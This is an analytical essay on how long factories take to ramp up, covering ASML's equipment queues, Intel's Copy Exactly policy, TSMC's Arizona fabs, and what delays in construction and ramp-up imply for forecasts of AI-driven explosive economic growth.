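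ASML's monopoly on these machines may also matter. It has little reason to fear losing impatient customers to a rival, and it expects to benefit from higher prices in 2027 and 2028. Its customers lose much more from a shortage. One month's output from TSMC's two Arizona fabs would go into more than $3 billion of goods, of which ASML would receive only a small part. A supplier that considers only its own profit will therefore build less capacity than its customers would like, even if it forecasts demand correctly.

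For the engineers at a new plant, the queue for equipment is a physical limit. A correct demand forecast would have shortened the queue, but the supplier needed it two or three years earlier, when nobody had a forecast the supplier could safely rely on.

### Suppliers have suppliers

Once a supplier decides to expand, it has to ramp up too. ASML buys about 80% of its materials and components from other companies, and about 900 suppliers provide the parts for its products. To build more machines, ASML needs many of those companies to expand as well. They need buildings, permits, trained staff and equipment, and they have to wait for some of that equipment. ASML also warns that lead times for components have grown as its machines have become more complex.

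Delays can add up along this chain when suppliers wait for orders before investing. Suppose that, to raise output, the company assembling the machines needs 18 months to add floor space, its optics supplier needs 24 months to add polishing machines, and the glass maker needs 12 months to add furnaces. If all three start on the same day, everything is ready after 24 months. But if each supplier waits for six months of higher orders from its customer before investing, the optics supplier starts in month 6 and the glass maker in month 12, and the optics are not ready until month 30. ASML's loans to Zeiss probably shorten this wait, because Zeiss risks less of its own money on ASML's forecast.

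Some steps at the far end of the chain take months no matter how much anyone knows. For example, each main mirror of the Giant Magellan Telescope, under construction in Chile, is 8.4 metres across, and the glass has to cool for two to three months after casting. If glass cools too quickly, the outside hardens and shrinks before the inside does, and the strain can crack it. Heat takes about four times as long to escape from a block that is twice as thick, so thick pieces need especially slow cooling. Large steel forgings also have to cool slowly for this reason.

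The mirrors in a lithography machine are much smaller than the telescope's, so the two to three months of cooling only illustrates how long such a step can take and is not an estimate for Zeiss. Cooling is a small part of the work even for the telescope, whose mirrors each take about four years to finish. Much of that time goes to grinding and polishing the surface, measuring it and polishing it again. These are learning cycles like those in a fab, and better analysis could reduce their number.

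A slow step also delays the start of an expansion more than it limits the final output. If each mirror occupies a furnace for three months, one furnace produces four mirrors a year and ten produce 40. With enough furnaces, the cooling time no longer limits output, but the first mirror from a new furnace still takes three months.

Lithography machines contain many chips, so a chip shortage can slow the production of the machines that would relieve it.

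### What AI could shorten without new buildings

The most promising changes get more out of existing equipment. If an optics supplier scraps 20% of its parts and AI helps its engineers halve that, the same machines produce 12.5% more good parts, 90 in every 100 instead of 80. This is the same work as raising yield in a fab.

Better scheduling could add to this. ASML already uses AI to help sequence its production phases. If scheduling raised output by another 10%, the two changes together would give about 24% more machines, and an 18-month queue would shrink to about 14.5 months. These percentages are invented, and the result holds only if both gains come at the slowest step in the chain. If customers responded by ordering more, the queue would stay long, but they would still receive more machines.

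Better machine design may offer more than either. ASML's current EUV machine prints 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model, so 65 new machines do the work of 89 old ones. Some improvements can also be installed on machines already in fabs. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's service business earned about €400 million more than forecast in the third quarter of 2026, largely because customers bought upgrades. An upgrade requires parts, technicians and some downtime, but the fab does not have to wait for a new machine. AI that helps engineers design better light sources or faster wafer handling would add capacity in this way.

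Substitutes for scarce parts would be easier to find for ordinary plant equipment than for ASML's EUV machines, where many components are so specialised that the company finds a second supplier uneconomic. If a pump is late because one controller is out of stock, an AI system could search thousands of catalogues for a replacement and rewrite the software to suit it. Somebody would still have to test the new part, and in a chemical plant the safety review would have to cover it.

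AI can do less to raise suppliers' confidence in demand than its forecasting ability might suggest. Orders for chip-making machines through 2030 depend on continued investment in data centres, interest rates and the supply of electricity. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies quoted in Khaleej Times, says investors doubt the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. A better model might narrow the range of forecasts, but a supplier would still have to risk its own money on one, so a down payment or a long contract is likely to persuade it sooner.

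### What needs hands, robots and floor space

Shortening other parts of the lead time takes more people or more buildings. Workers have to assemble each machine and technicians have to install it. ASML finds that engineers with the right experience are scarce and rarely available from other industries, so it has to train them. AI could speed up the training and guide a less experienced technician through a repair. Robots that could do the assembly would save more, but their makers would first have to build them and then show that they can work on machines worth €240 million without damaging them.

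New buildings take years, including the wait for permits. The Eindhoven site will not add capacity before 2029, however well its engineers plan the work inside. AI could help prepare permit applications, but a local authority still has to decide on them.

A plant's owner can overlap much of a machine's lead time with construction by ordering early. Construction at TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 27 months before the main equipment phase began, so a machine with an 18-month lead time would have arrived on time if TSMC had ordered it within the first nine months. If AI and faster building methods cut construction to 12 months, a machine ordered on the first day would arrive six months after the building was ready. To avoid that delay, the owner would have to order the machine six months before construction started, when the owner is least certain of needing it.

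## How much of a ramp-up remains when the answers are known

Some engineers start up a new plant when their firm already runs the same process elsewhere. They receive a recipe that works at full scale, along with the settings, the known faults and the cures. The time they still need to reach full output after the machines arrive is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the ramp-up that remains when most of the answers are known. Even these engineers don't have a complete list of the new plant's future faults.

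### Intel's ban on improvements

Chipmakers used to treat a new fab as a chance to improve the process. Engineers bought the latest model of each machine, sometimes from a new supplier, and changed the recipe to suit the fab's own methods. According to Intel (1998), the company's yields fell so predictably each time a process moved to a new fab that people called the dip the "Intel U", after the shape of the graph.

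When Intel moved a process with 1.0-micron features into its second and third fabs, engineers there made many changes and then needed several months of special effort to catch up. By then the first fab had moved further ahead. With the 0.8-micron process, a reliability problem delayed a new fab and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blamed uncontrolled changes by engineers for limiting output during the 1.0-micron ramp-up.

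Around 1991, Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. Processes had become sensitive to things earlier engineers could ignore, such as air pressure, the temperature of the rinse water, and the length of a cooling hose, which in one case had a catastrophic effect.

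This approach avoids the problem that the designers of the component placer had, who could not tell that the colour of a circuit board would matter. An engineer who copies the hose does not need to know that its length matters.

Intel's engineers then compared the new fab with the original at four levels: the inputs to each machine (gases, temperatures and power), the result of each step, the electrical behaviour of test structures, and the finished chips. If something did not match, they had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, since that could upset something nobody was measuring. Anyone could still pursue a good idea, but the fabs had to adopt it together.

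Two new fabs came on line with the 0.5-micron process at the same yield as the development fab. By 1998, Intel described equal yields from the first test wafer as routine. Copying also made faults easier to find. When a subtle problem appeared in the metal wiring of the 0.5-micron chips, engineers reviewed the few places where the fabs differed, picked two suspects, and within a week traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe. Intel estimates the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

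Copying also shortened some of the wait for proof. Intel reports that many delays caused by customers' own tests disappeared once customers understood the method.

This is Intel's account of its own policy, by a manager who had helped start up its fabs. Intel was also improving in other ways during those years, so we can't tell from comparing generations how much of the gain came from copying. A perfect copy only matches the original's yield, so if the development fab is still at 50%, the new fab also starts at 50%, and engineers at both sites have to raise it from there.

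### When it pays to freeze the recipe

Terwiesch and Xu built a mathematical model of when a ban on changes makes sense. They separate two kinds of progress that older models of learning combined. Engineers can get better at running the current recipe, which raises the yield, or they can improve the recipe itself, which lowers the cost of each wafer. Improving the recipe makes some of what they have learned obsolete. Terwiesch and Xu compare this to a pianist who has perfected an easy piece and plays badly for a while after moving to a harder one.

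In simplified notation, let $K$ be how well the plant knows its current recipe. Then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = aL - bM$$

where $L$ is the effort that engineers put into learning, $M$ is the rate at which they modify the recipe, $a$ measures how easy the process is to learn, and $b$ measures how much each modification disrupts it.

A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. A wafer costs $10,000 to process and carries 100 chips. A new machine would cut that cost by 10%, but it would raise the share of bad chips by two-fifths until the engineers learned to run it.

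| | Change made at 50% yield | Change made at 90% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Yield after the change | 30% | 86% |
| Cost per working chip before | $200 | $111 |
| Cost per working chip after | $300 | $105 |

The same machine makes each working chip 50% more expensive early in the ramp-up and 6% cheaper later. Terwiesch and Xu show that postponing a change can be the best plan even if the change itself is free. In one of their numerical examples, a plant that starts with little knowledge makes no changes for a time and puts its effort into learning.

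They find that a freeze is worthwhile when the plant knows little about the process at the start, when the process is hard to improve, and when small changes disrupt it badly. A freeze is also worthwhile when the product has a short life, because a few weeks of low yield then cost a larger share of its total sales. Steep growth in demand also favors a freeze, since low yields do the most damage when orders are rising quickly.

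Freezing the process delays the savings that a better recipe would bring, and it requires the firm to buy the same machines that the development fab used, even if suppliers now sell better ones. Terwiesch and Xu quote a marketing director at an equipment maker who complained that Intel used some of the oldest equipment in the business. He had newer equipment to sell, but most of Intel's competitors also preferred to keep changing their processes during a ramp-up.

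The model explains why a freeze can be sensible but doesn't show how many months it saves. It covers a single plant and leaves out uncertainty, and its results depend on the curves Terwiesch and Xu chose. The Intel Foundation paid for part of the work.

If AI makes a process easier to learn, the model implies that each recipe change does less lasting harm, and in its numerical examples the plant then changes the recipe more. Owners might therefore use some of this gain to get a cheaper process, and the ramp-up would shorten by less than the faster learning would allow.

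### TSMC's copies in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab runs a process that was already established in Taiwan, and its reported yields overtook Taiwan's about six months after the first test wafers. Rick Cassidy, president of TSMC's American business, said in an October 2024 webinar that the fab's yield was 4% higher than at comparable sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. TSMC was then waiting for $6.6 billion in American grants, so it had a reason to present the fab well.

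Even so, the fab had not finished ramping up. Wang and Kuo, in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*, report that in January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described key performance measures in Arizona as approaching those in Taiwan, so at least some were still behind 15 months after Cassidy's claim about yields. TrendForce relays figures that put the Arizona business's profit in the second quarter of 2026 at NT$17.3 billion, about four times that of a year earlier. Profit also depends on prices and depreciation, but a fourfold rise suggests that output was still growing long after yields had caught up.

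In April 2026, Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and "another one to two years to ramp it up" (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a chip factory, and he had an interest in making the business look hard to enter. His figure also covers fabs with new processes, which TSMC starts in Taiwan to keep them close to its researchers.

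The second Arizona fab will be a better test of how quickly TSMC can copy an existing process, because it will use a 3-nanometre process that the company has run in volume since late 2022. Production equipment is due to arrive in the last quarter of 2026 and volume production to start in the third quarter of 2027. That would be a gap of six to 12 months, compared with 15 to 17 months at the first fab. Wei says TSMC is more confident there because of the experience it has gained in Arizona.

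These are still plans, and TSMC has changed them before. It first planned to open the second fab in 2026, then postponed it to 2027 or 2028, according to Taipei Times (2024). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC later chose a date earlier than 2028 because American customers pressed for it. The process was running in Taiwan throughout, so gaps in TSMC's knowledge of the recipe are unlikely to explain the changes.

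### What engineers cannot copy

Some of the ramp-up time that remains in a copied fab goes to learning about the new site, because engineers cannot copy everything the original plant depends on. Intel had to allow for Europe's different electrical voltage and frequency. Water, air and gas pipe routes also differ between sites, and engineers have to measure these differences before they can correct for them.

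Staff are harder to copy than machines. The first Arizona fab had a shortage of installers, and workers there struggled with safety and management problems. New technicians need practice even when they have documents from Taiwan.

Intel found that its equipment and materials suppliers were constantly improving their products, and it required them to introduce each change in the development fab before the other fabs. If a copied plant buys a chemical from a nearby supplier, small impurities may differ from those in the original, and the plant's engineers then have to check for any effect on their own wafers. TSMC's *YED*, an advertisement for yield engineers, shows that the Arizona site has its own department for reducing defects and raising yields.

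A new fab that matches the yields of existing fabs may not match their costs. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said it expects new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four points later.

A copied fab therefore probably takes longer than its physical steps require, because some of the time goes to learning local facts, training, and waiting for customers. If TSMC meets its dates, the physical steps between the arrival of production equipment and the start of volume production take at most six to 12 months, and perhaps much less.

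The ramp-up of a copied plant does not show that AI could do as well with a new process, because the answers that engineers bring to Arizona came from wafers already run in Taiwan.

### Adding up the parts

For a plant with a new process, a rough estimate has to come from the parts of the ramp-up. If the parts follow one another, then

$$\frac{\text{new time}}{\text{old time}} = \sum_i \frac{\text{share}_i}{\text{speed-up}_i}$$

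where each share is that part's fraction of the old ramp-up. Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

The shares and speed-ups below are illustrative.

| Part of the ramp-up | Share of old time | Speed-up | Old time remaining | Overall speed-up if AI halved the remaining time for this part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
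| Diagnosis | 30% | 10× | 3% | 2.3× |
| Experiments | 40% | 2× | 20% | 2.8× |
| Curing, burn-in and other waiting | 15% | 1.2× | 12.5% | 2.5× |
| Safe-limit testing | 15% | 1.5× | 10% | 2.5× |
| Total | 100% | 2.2× | 45.5% | |

An 18-month ramp-up would take just over eight months. Making diagnosis infinitely fast would remove only the 3% it still takes, making the whole ramp-up about 2.35 times faster than it was originally. Experiments take 44% of the remaining time, so halving them again would save far more time.

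A tenfold speed-up in diagnosis is a generous assumption. The earlier estimate that AI could save a third to three-quarters of diagnosis time implies a speed-up of 1.5 to four times. If diagnosis is four times as fast, the whole ramp-up is twice as fast. If diagnosis is 1.5 times as fast, the ramp-up is 1.6 times as fast. Improving AI diagnosis from bad to moderately good therefore shortens the ramp-up a lot more than improving it from good to perfect, which makes hardly any difference.

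The speed-up in experiments is even more important. In the earlier year of trials, instant thinking alone made the programme 1.15 times faster, while fewer rounds and partial runs made it 3.1 times faster. With everything else unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1.7 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

The shares differ between plants as well. The next table keeps the original speed-ups and uses invented shares for four kinds of plant.

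| Plant | Diagnosis | Experiments | Waiting | Safe-limit testing | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line with new control software | 60% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 3.1× |
| Fab with a new process | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% | 1.9× |
| Chemical plant | 25% | 15% | 20% | 40% | 1.9× |
| Fab that copies another | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% | 1.6× |

The copied fab gains least because its engineers already have most of the answers, and much of its waiting is for people and machines.

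These examples do not include a separate share for equipment lead times. Suppose a plant spends a quarter of its ramp-up waiting for machines, AI cannot shorten that wait, and the rest shrinks to 0.455 of its old length, as in the first table. The ramp-up then takes $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.455 = 0.59$ of its old time, so it is only 1.7 times faster.

### Where the sum misleads

In most plants the parts of a ramp-up overlap, but the formula treats them as a sequence. In a 12-month ramp-up, for example, machines might still be arriving during the first six months while engineers diagnose faults in those already installed, and experiments might fill the other six. With the speed-ups from the first table, diagnosis would shrink to under three weeks, but the last machine would still take five months to arrive. Experiments would take three months, so the ramp-up would last eight months and be 1.5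 times as fast. The formula would give 2.1 times if the first six months were split equally between diagnosis and waiting for machines.

Overlap can also work in AI's favour. Virtual commissioning, for example, takes much of the software testing out of the ramp-up, and a speed-up figure for on-site testing would not capture that.

AI may also change the process instead of doing the same steps faster. Short-loop trials and the 20-minute first charge for batteries are examples, and faster analysis alone could not have brought the same savings. Estimates based on today's steps will miss such changes, and nobody can predict how many there will be.

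Finally, a plant can earn money before its ramp-up ends. If output rises steadily from zero over 18 months, the owner loses nine months of full production. Shortening the ramp-up to 8.2 months reduces the loss to 4.1 months, so the owner gains about five months of output from a ramp-up that is almost ten months shorter. An owner who lacks orders could also sell the plant to a firm that has them, and the buyer might fill it sooner than better engineering would.

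### An estimate from inside a fab

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States has published an estimate of how chip production would change if AI could do all the work people do at a computer, ten times as fast. The engineer estimates that capacity would grow 20% to 30% faster over the next two to three years. Total chipmaking capacity would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year instead of 7%, and capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below, which include those for AI, would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% instead of 14%.

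The engineer expects AI to help a great deal with finding defects, choosing settings, designing buildings, planning construction and training technicians. But lithography machines would still be scarce, concrete and burn-in would still take time, and wafers would still need months to go through the plant. Leading-edge fabs have historically taken one to two years to raise their yields.

The engineer argues that simulation could not replace those wafers because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and no model captures all such interactions. Some faults appear only at full production volume. Others do not show up in the sensor data, so AI would have nothing to analyse.

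The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because machines already move the wafers and people mostly do maintenance and repair. A robot that installed the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so owners would test robots for months before trusting them.

The engineer is 70% to 80% confident about which constraints matter but much less sure about the growth figures, and calls them a guess based on experience and reading. Much of the information needed for a better one belongs to companies that do not publish it. The engineer also wrote the analysis with heavy use of a language model. Five kinds of evidence would change the engineer's mind:

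- a simulation that predicted yield without wafer runs
- growth in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years
- concrete that reached full strength in hours without losing its soundness
- a new way to print fine patterns that needed no EUV machines and that suppliers could build quickly
- past cases in which automation removed the need for trial and error in a complex physical system

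Some of these tests are stricter than they need to be. Builders, for example, can usually start the next job well before concrete reaches full strength. Intel's copied fabs are a partial example of the last kind of evidence. Engineers there avoided repeating most of the trial and error by reusing results from another fab, but the original fab still needed those trials.

The engineer may underrate the shortage of technicians by treating it as a training problem that money and AI could solve fairly quickly. A lack of skilled installers led TSMC to move its target for opening the first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025. The fab started volume production in late 2024, so the shortage delayed it less than TSMC had feared.

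There are stronger reasons to think the estimate is too low. Chipmakers can get more output from machines they already own. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and raising productivity at all its sites, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This is largely engineering work, so AI could plausibly speed it up without new lithography machines.

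The 14% baseline also looks out of date. ASML plans to make about 30% more EUV machines in each of the next two years. If yearly additions to leading-edge capacity grew as fast and nobody retired old machines, the growth rate would rise from 14% to 16% next year and 18% the year after. This planned expansion would match the engineer's whole gain from AI.

The engineer also assumes that investment stays on its existing path. AI that could do all desk work would make chips far more valuable, and chipmakers would invest more in response. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and by July it had raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion. More money cannot produce a lithography machine next month, but over five or ten years it can pay for new suppliers and factories. The estimate covers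 two to three years, when physical limits are tightest, so it is a poor guide to a decade.

A rough calculation supports the engineer's figure for the short term. Suppose AI shortened the ramp-up of every leading-edge fab by six months, which is about what a 2.2-fold speed-up would save on a one-year ramp-up. At 14% a year, six months of growth is worth 6.8%. If the industry gained that over two years, capacity would grow by

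$$\sqrt{1.14^2 \times 1.068} - 1 \approx 17.8\%$$

a year, close to the top of the engineer's range. The calculation assumes that the machines arrive in time for the faster ramp-ups. After the two years, growth would fall back to 14% unless suppliers delivered more machines.

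## What ramp-up time does to arguments for explosive growth

Three or four extra percentage points a year in chipmaking capacity would be a small gain compared with the explosive growth that some researchers expect AI to bring to the whole economy. Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years.

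The Samsung engineer's estimate is based on the assumption that the supply of chipmaking machines is nearly fixed for a few years. People who expect explosive growth drop that assumption because they think AI-run machines will build more machines, including the ones that make chips. The speed of growth then depends on how long each round of building takes, including ramp-up.

### Machines that build machines

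Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, set out this argument step by step. They wrote it at Forethought, a research organisation, and describe it as a rough research note. They expect the following:

1. AI automates thinking before physical work, because thinking tasks leave more data to learn from and need no robots.
2. AI then directs human manual workers. Better work from each person doubles output, better-run firms triple it, and people moving out of desk jobs double it again, for a total of about ten times.
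3. Robots take over the physical work. No single robot copies itself, but a network of automated factories can make every machine in the network.
4. The stock of robots and other machines first doubles in about a year.
5. Making more robots teaches the makers how to build them more cheaply, so later doublings take less time.
6. Very small machines eventually double in days or weeks.

Ramp-up time mainly affects how long the first doubling takes and how much faster later doublings can get. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar loop and predicts that it would start gradually, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots.

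### Where the one-year figure comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. They give more weight to a comparison between what factories produce in a year and what their buildings and machines are worth. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new factories a year could double the stock in one year. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) The calculation gives

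$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

They then adjust this figure. The real time should be longer, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and labour makes up roughly half of the cost of new equipment. But automated factories can run day and night, which they think more than makes up for the labour cost. They estimate that very capable AI managers could also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

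Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They lengthen this estimate to between one and two years. Today's price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the factory has to pay for itself in one year, so its cost per robot rises tenfold. Factories would also have to be built in weeks to keep pace with a five-month doubling. They then shorten the estimate back to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human thinking that makes up part of a robot's price.

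The two methods agree partly because both include a large gain from AI management. Both also assume that all output goes into making more machines. Davidson and Hadshar end the appendix with a more cautious estimate, a first doubling time of "a few years, rather than months or decades". They note that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

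### Does the estimate allow for ramp-up?

Davidson and Hadshar account for the time it takes to build a factory but not the time it takes to reach full output. They make only a small correction even for construction, arguing that ambitious firms have built large factories in under a year.

The 2022 American manufacturing statistics reflect ramp-up only slightly, because manufacturing capital grows slowly and most of it is in plants that have been running for years. If capital doubled every year, 65% of it would be less than 18 months old. With 18-month ramp-ups, most of the world's factories would be ramping up at any moment, and they would produce much less per dollar of capital than American factories did in 2022. The one-year estimate is therefore based on a level of productivity that such fast growth would lower.

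Robot makers already face slow ramp-ups. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Agility's RoboFab factory makes 150 to 500 humanoid robots a year against a target of 10,000. Slow learning may not be the only reason for the gap, since most humanoid robots cannot yet do much useful work and few customers need them.

They also report that Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is the best that builders in China can do. Most Chinese factories take 10 to 12 months, and equivalent Western projects typically take two years or more. Trial production is only the start of a ramp-up, so the Tesla plant took longer than eight months to reach full output.

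### A model with a delay

A simple model shows how much these delays matter. Let $K$ be the stock of working machinery and $a$ the amount of new machinery that each unit can make in a year. If all new machinery worked immediately, the stock would grow at the rate $a$. Suppose instead that machinery becomes productive only after a lag of $L$ years, which covers both construction and ramp-up. The machinery that starts work today is then what the economy made $L$ years ago:

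$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,K(t-L)$$

If the stock grows at a constant rate $g$, it was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gL}$ at that earlier time, so

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

Setting $a = 0.693$ gives a doubling time of one year when there is no lag, which matches Forethought's estimate. The table shows the doubling time in years for longer lags and better machinery.

| Machinery | No lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
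|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as in the estimate | 1 | 1.56 | 2 |
| Four times as productive | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Sixteen times as productive | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

The lag matters more as machinery improves. Without a lag, machinery that is 16 times as productive doubles the stock 16 times as fast. With a two-year lag, it doubles the stock only 3.3 times as fast, because most of the doubling time is then spent waiting.

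But a lag has to be very long to rule out explosive growth. With the machinery in the first row, growth falls below 30% a year only when the lag passes about 3.7 years. With machinery four times as productive, the lag would have to pass nine years.

The lag for chip factories is near the shorter of these limits. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years to reach volume production, then ramped up over another 18 months. Counting half of the ramp-up, the lag was about 4.25 years. If every plant in the economy were that slow, growth would be about 28% a year. Most factories are much simpler than a fab, so the average lag would probably be shorter.

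The effect of ramp-up alone is smaller. The next table assumes that every plant takes 12 months to build and counts half of its ramp-up as delay. The middle row uses a ramp-up of 8.2 months, which is an 18-month ramp-up shortened by the 2.2-fold speed-up from the earlier illustrative estimate.

| Ramp-up | Average lag | Doubling time | Doubling time with machinery four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
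| 18 months | 21 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| 8.2 months | 16 months | 21 months | 10 months |
| None | 12 months | 19 months | 8 months |

AI that more than halved every ramp-up would shorten a 23-month doubling time by only about two months. Removing the ramp-up entirely would save only four months, because the plants would still take a year to build.

Ramp-up delays also cannot explain why the economy grows slowly today. For delays alone to hold growth to 3% a year, new plants would have to take more than a century to start working. Growth is slow mainly because people consume most of what the economy makes and because factories need workers, whose numbers rise slowly.

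### What the model leaves out

The assumption that all output becomes new machinery matters more than the lag. If owners reinvested a fifth of output, about the share Americans invest today, the stock of machinery would double in five years with no lag and in just over six with a two-year lag. Growth would be between 12% and 15% a year, well short of explosive. The owners of a fully automated economy might reinvest far more, but they might also prefer to spend the money, and engineering estimates can't settle which they would choose.

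The model also gives everything the same lag, while a real economy needs some things that take much longer than others. Suppose 5% of capital is mines that take three years to open, and the rest takes one year. A unit of working capital then requires spending at two different times, and the growth rate solves

$$a = g\left(0.95\,e^{g} + 0.05\,e^{3g}\right)$$

With $a = 0.693$, the doubling time is 1.63 years, compared with 1.56 if nothing took longer than a year. The mines add less than a month because they are a small part of the cost and the economy can build more of them at once.

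This works only if somebody orders the mines three years early. At that growth rate, demand will be 3.6 times as large by the time a mine opens, so its owner has to invest for demand that does not exist yet. ASML and the memory chip makers were unwilling to take a much smaller risk. If mining companies waited until the demand arrived, the shortage of ore would delay every other plant.

The model also assumes that machinery stays equally productive however much of it there is, but the best mines and building sites would run out first. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to become the limit eventually. They doubt that raw materials will, because people have worked around past shortages by finding substitutes and new deposits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names natural resources as the eventual limit.

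However, the model leaves out factories that already exist. Denain and Rivière cite a Ford plant in Louisville, Kentucky, that switched to making electric cars in eight to ten months. During the Second World War, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year and fighter plane production 2.8-fold, largely because the government converted car factories to military work. Synthetic rubber had almost no existing industry to build on, and production took four years to ramp up despite huge government spending.

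Converting existing factories can make the first few doublings of robot production much faster than the model implies, but it takes those factories from other industries, so the whole economy cannot grow that way. Once robot makers have taken over the suitable factories, they have to build new ones and wait for them to start up.

### Copying plants or improving them

An economy can grow by building more copies of plants it already knows how to run. Each copy ramps up fairly quickly, as Intel's copied fabs did. If inputs aren't scarce, the stock of plants then doubles at regular intervals. Accelerating growth requires better plants, and engineers have to learn to run each new design.

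Davidson and Hadshar base their predicted acceleration on experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. For the economy as a whole, they cite three doublings.

If the first doubling takes one year and an improvement halves the doubling time after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. The total stays under six years, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would stop the growth long before the number of machines became infinite, but the calculation shows how quickly it could accelerate.

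A one-year lag between production and use slows growth a great deal. The doubling time starts at 1.56 years, falls to one year after the first three doublings and to 0.69 years after the next three. Nine doublings, which multiply the stock by 512, take nearly ten years instead of the five and a quarter they would take without the lag. A fixed lag also keeps the stock from becoming infinite in a finite time, because what comes into use in any year depends entirely on what factories made the year before.

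This still assumes that a new design has the same lag as a copy. If the new design needs an extra $D$ years of ramp-up, owners could use that time to multiply their existing plants by $e^{gD}$, so the new plant has to be at least that many times as productive to be worth building. When capital doubles every year, a new design that takes six extra months to ramp up must be at least 41% more productive. At a growth rate of 3%, it needs to be only 1.5% more productive.

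The faster the economy grows, the more good ideas plant owners would rationally ignore. Terwiesch and Xu's model of a single plant has a similar result, in which steep growth in demand favours keeping the production recipe unchanged.

Owners can avoid most of this loss by testing the new design in one pilot plant while they copy the old design everywhere else, then copying the pilot plant once it works. The ramp-up then holds back only a tiny share of the economy's capital, but it still sets a minimum time between one generation of plants and the next. If building and debugging a pilot plant takes two years, the first improvement in the example above arrives on schedule, since the experience curve takes three years to produce it. The second should follow 18 months later and the third nine months after that, but neither gap is long enough to build and debug a new pilot plant. From then on,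 the pilot plants limit how fast the improvements arrive, however many robots the economy has made.

### How many improvements can engineers test at once?

The wait for pilot plants is an example of a more general limit that Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, describes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would probably need several learning cycles, one after another.

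Standard growth models leave this limit out. They allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers but still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell argues that researchers also need tools for dividing up the work and combining the results, such as an accurate simulator that can test many changes to a production line at once. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools, limits progress.

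He describes three outcomes after AI automates research. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, growth explodes as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they only keep pace with technology in general, growth may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

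Trammell thinks a technological explosion is still likely, but he does not claim to know which outcome would occur, because hardly anyone has tried to measure how well research can run in parallel. He also expects better robots to make rebuilding a factory quicker. In a fab, short-loop experiments and simulations can also help, but they cannot yet replace full-length runs.

### The economic case for an explosion

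Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report that AI could bring explosive growth, and his argument does not depend on robots alone. According to the review *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he starts from a loop that has long driven growth, in which new ideas support a larger population and more people have more ideas. AI could take the place of people in this loop. He estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time to bring 30% growth by 2100.

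In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider the objection that AI will automate the economy so gradually that the gains spread over many decades. They reply that this would happen only if AI needed far more computing power and data to do every job than to start speeding up growth. They also argue that automating the last tasks matters most, because it removes the last bottlenecks in production. They find it hard to construct a scenario in which full automation is possible but growth is not explosive.

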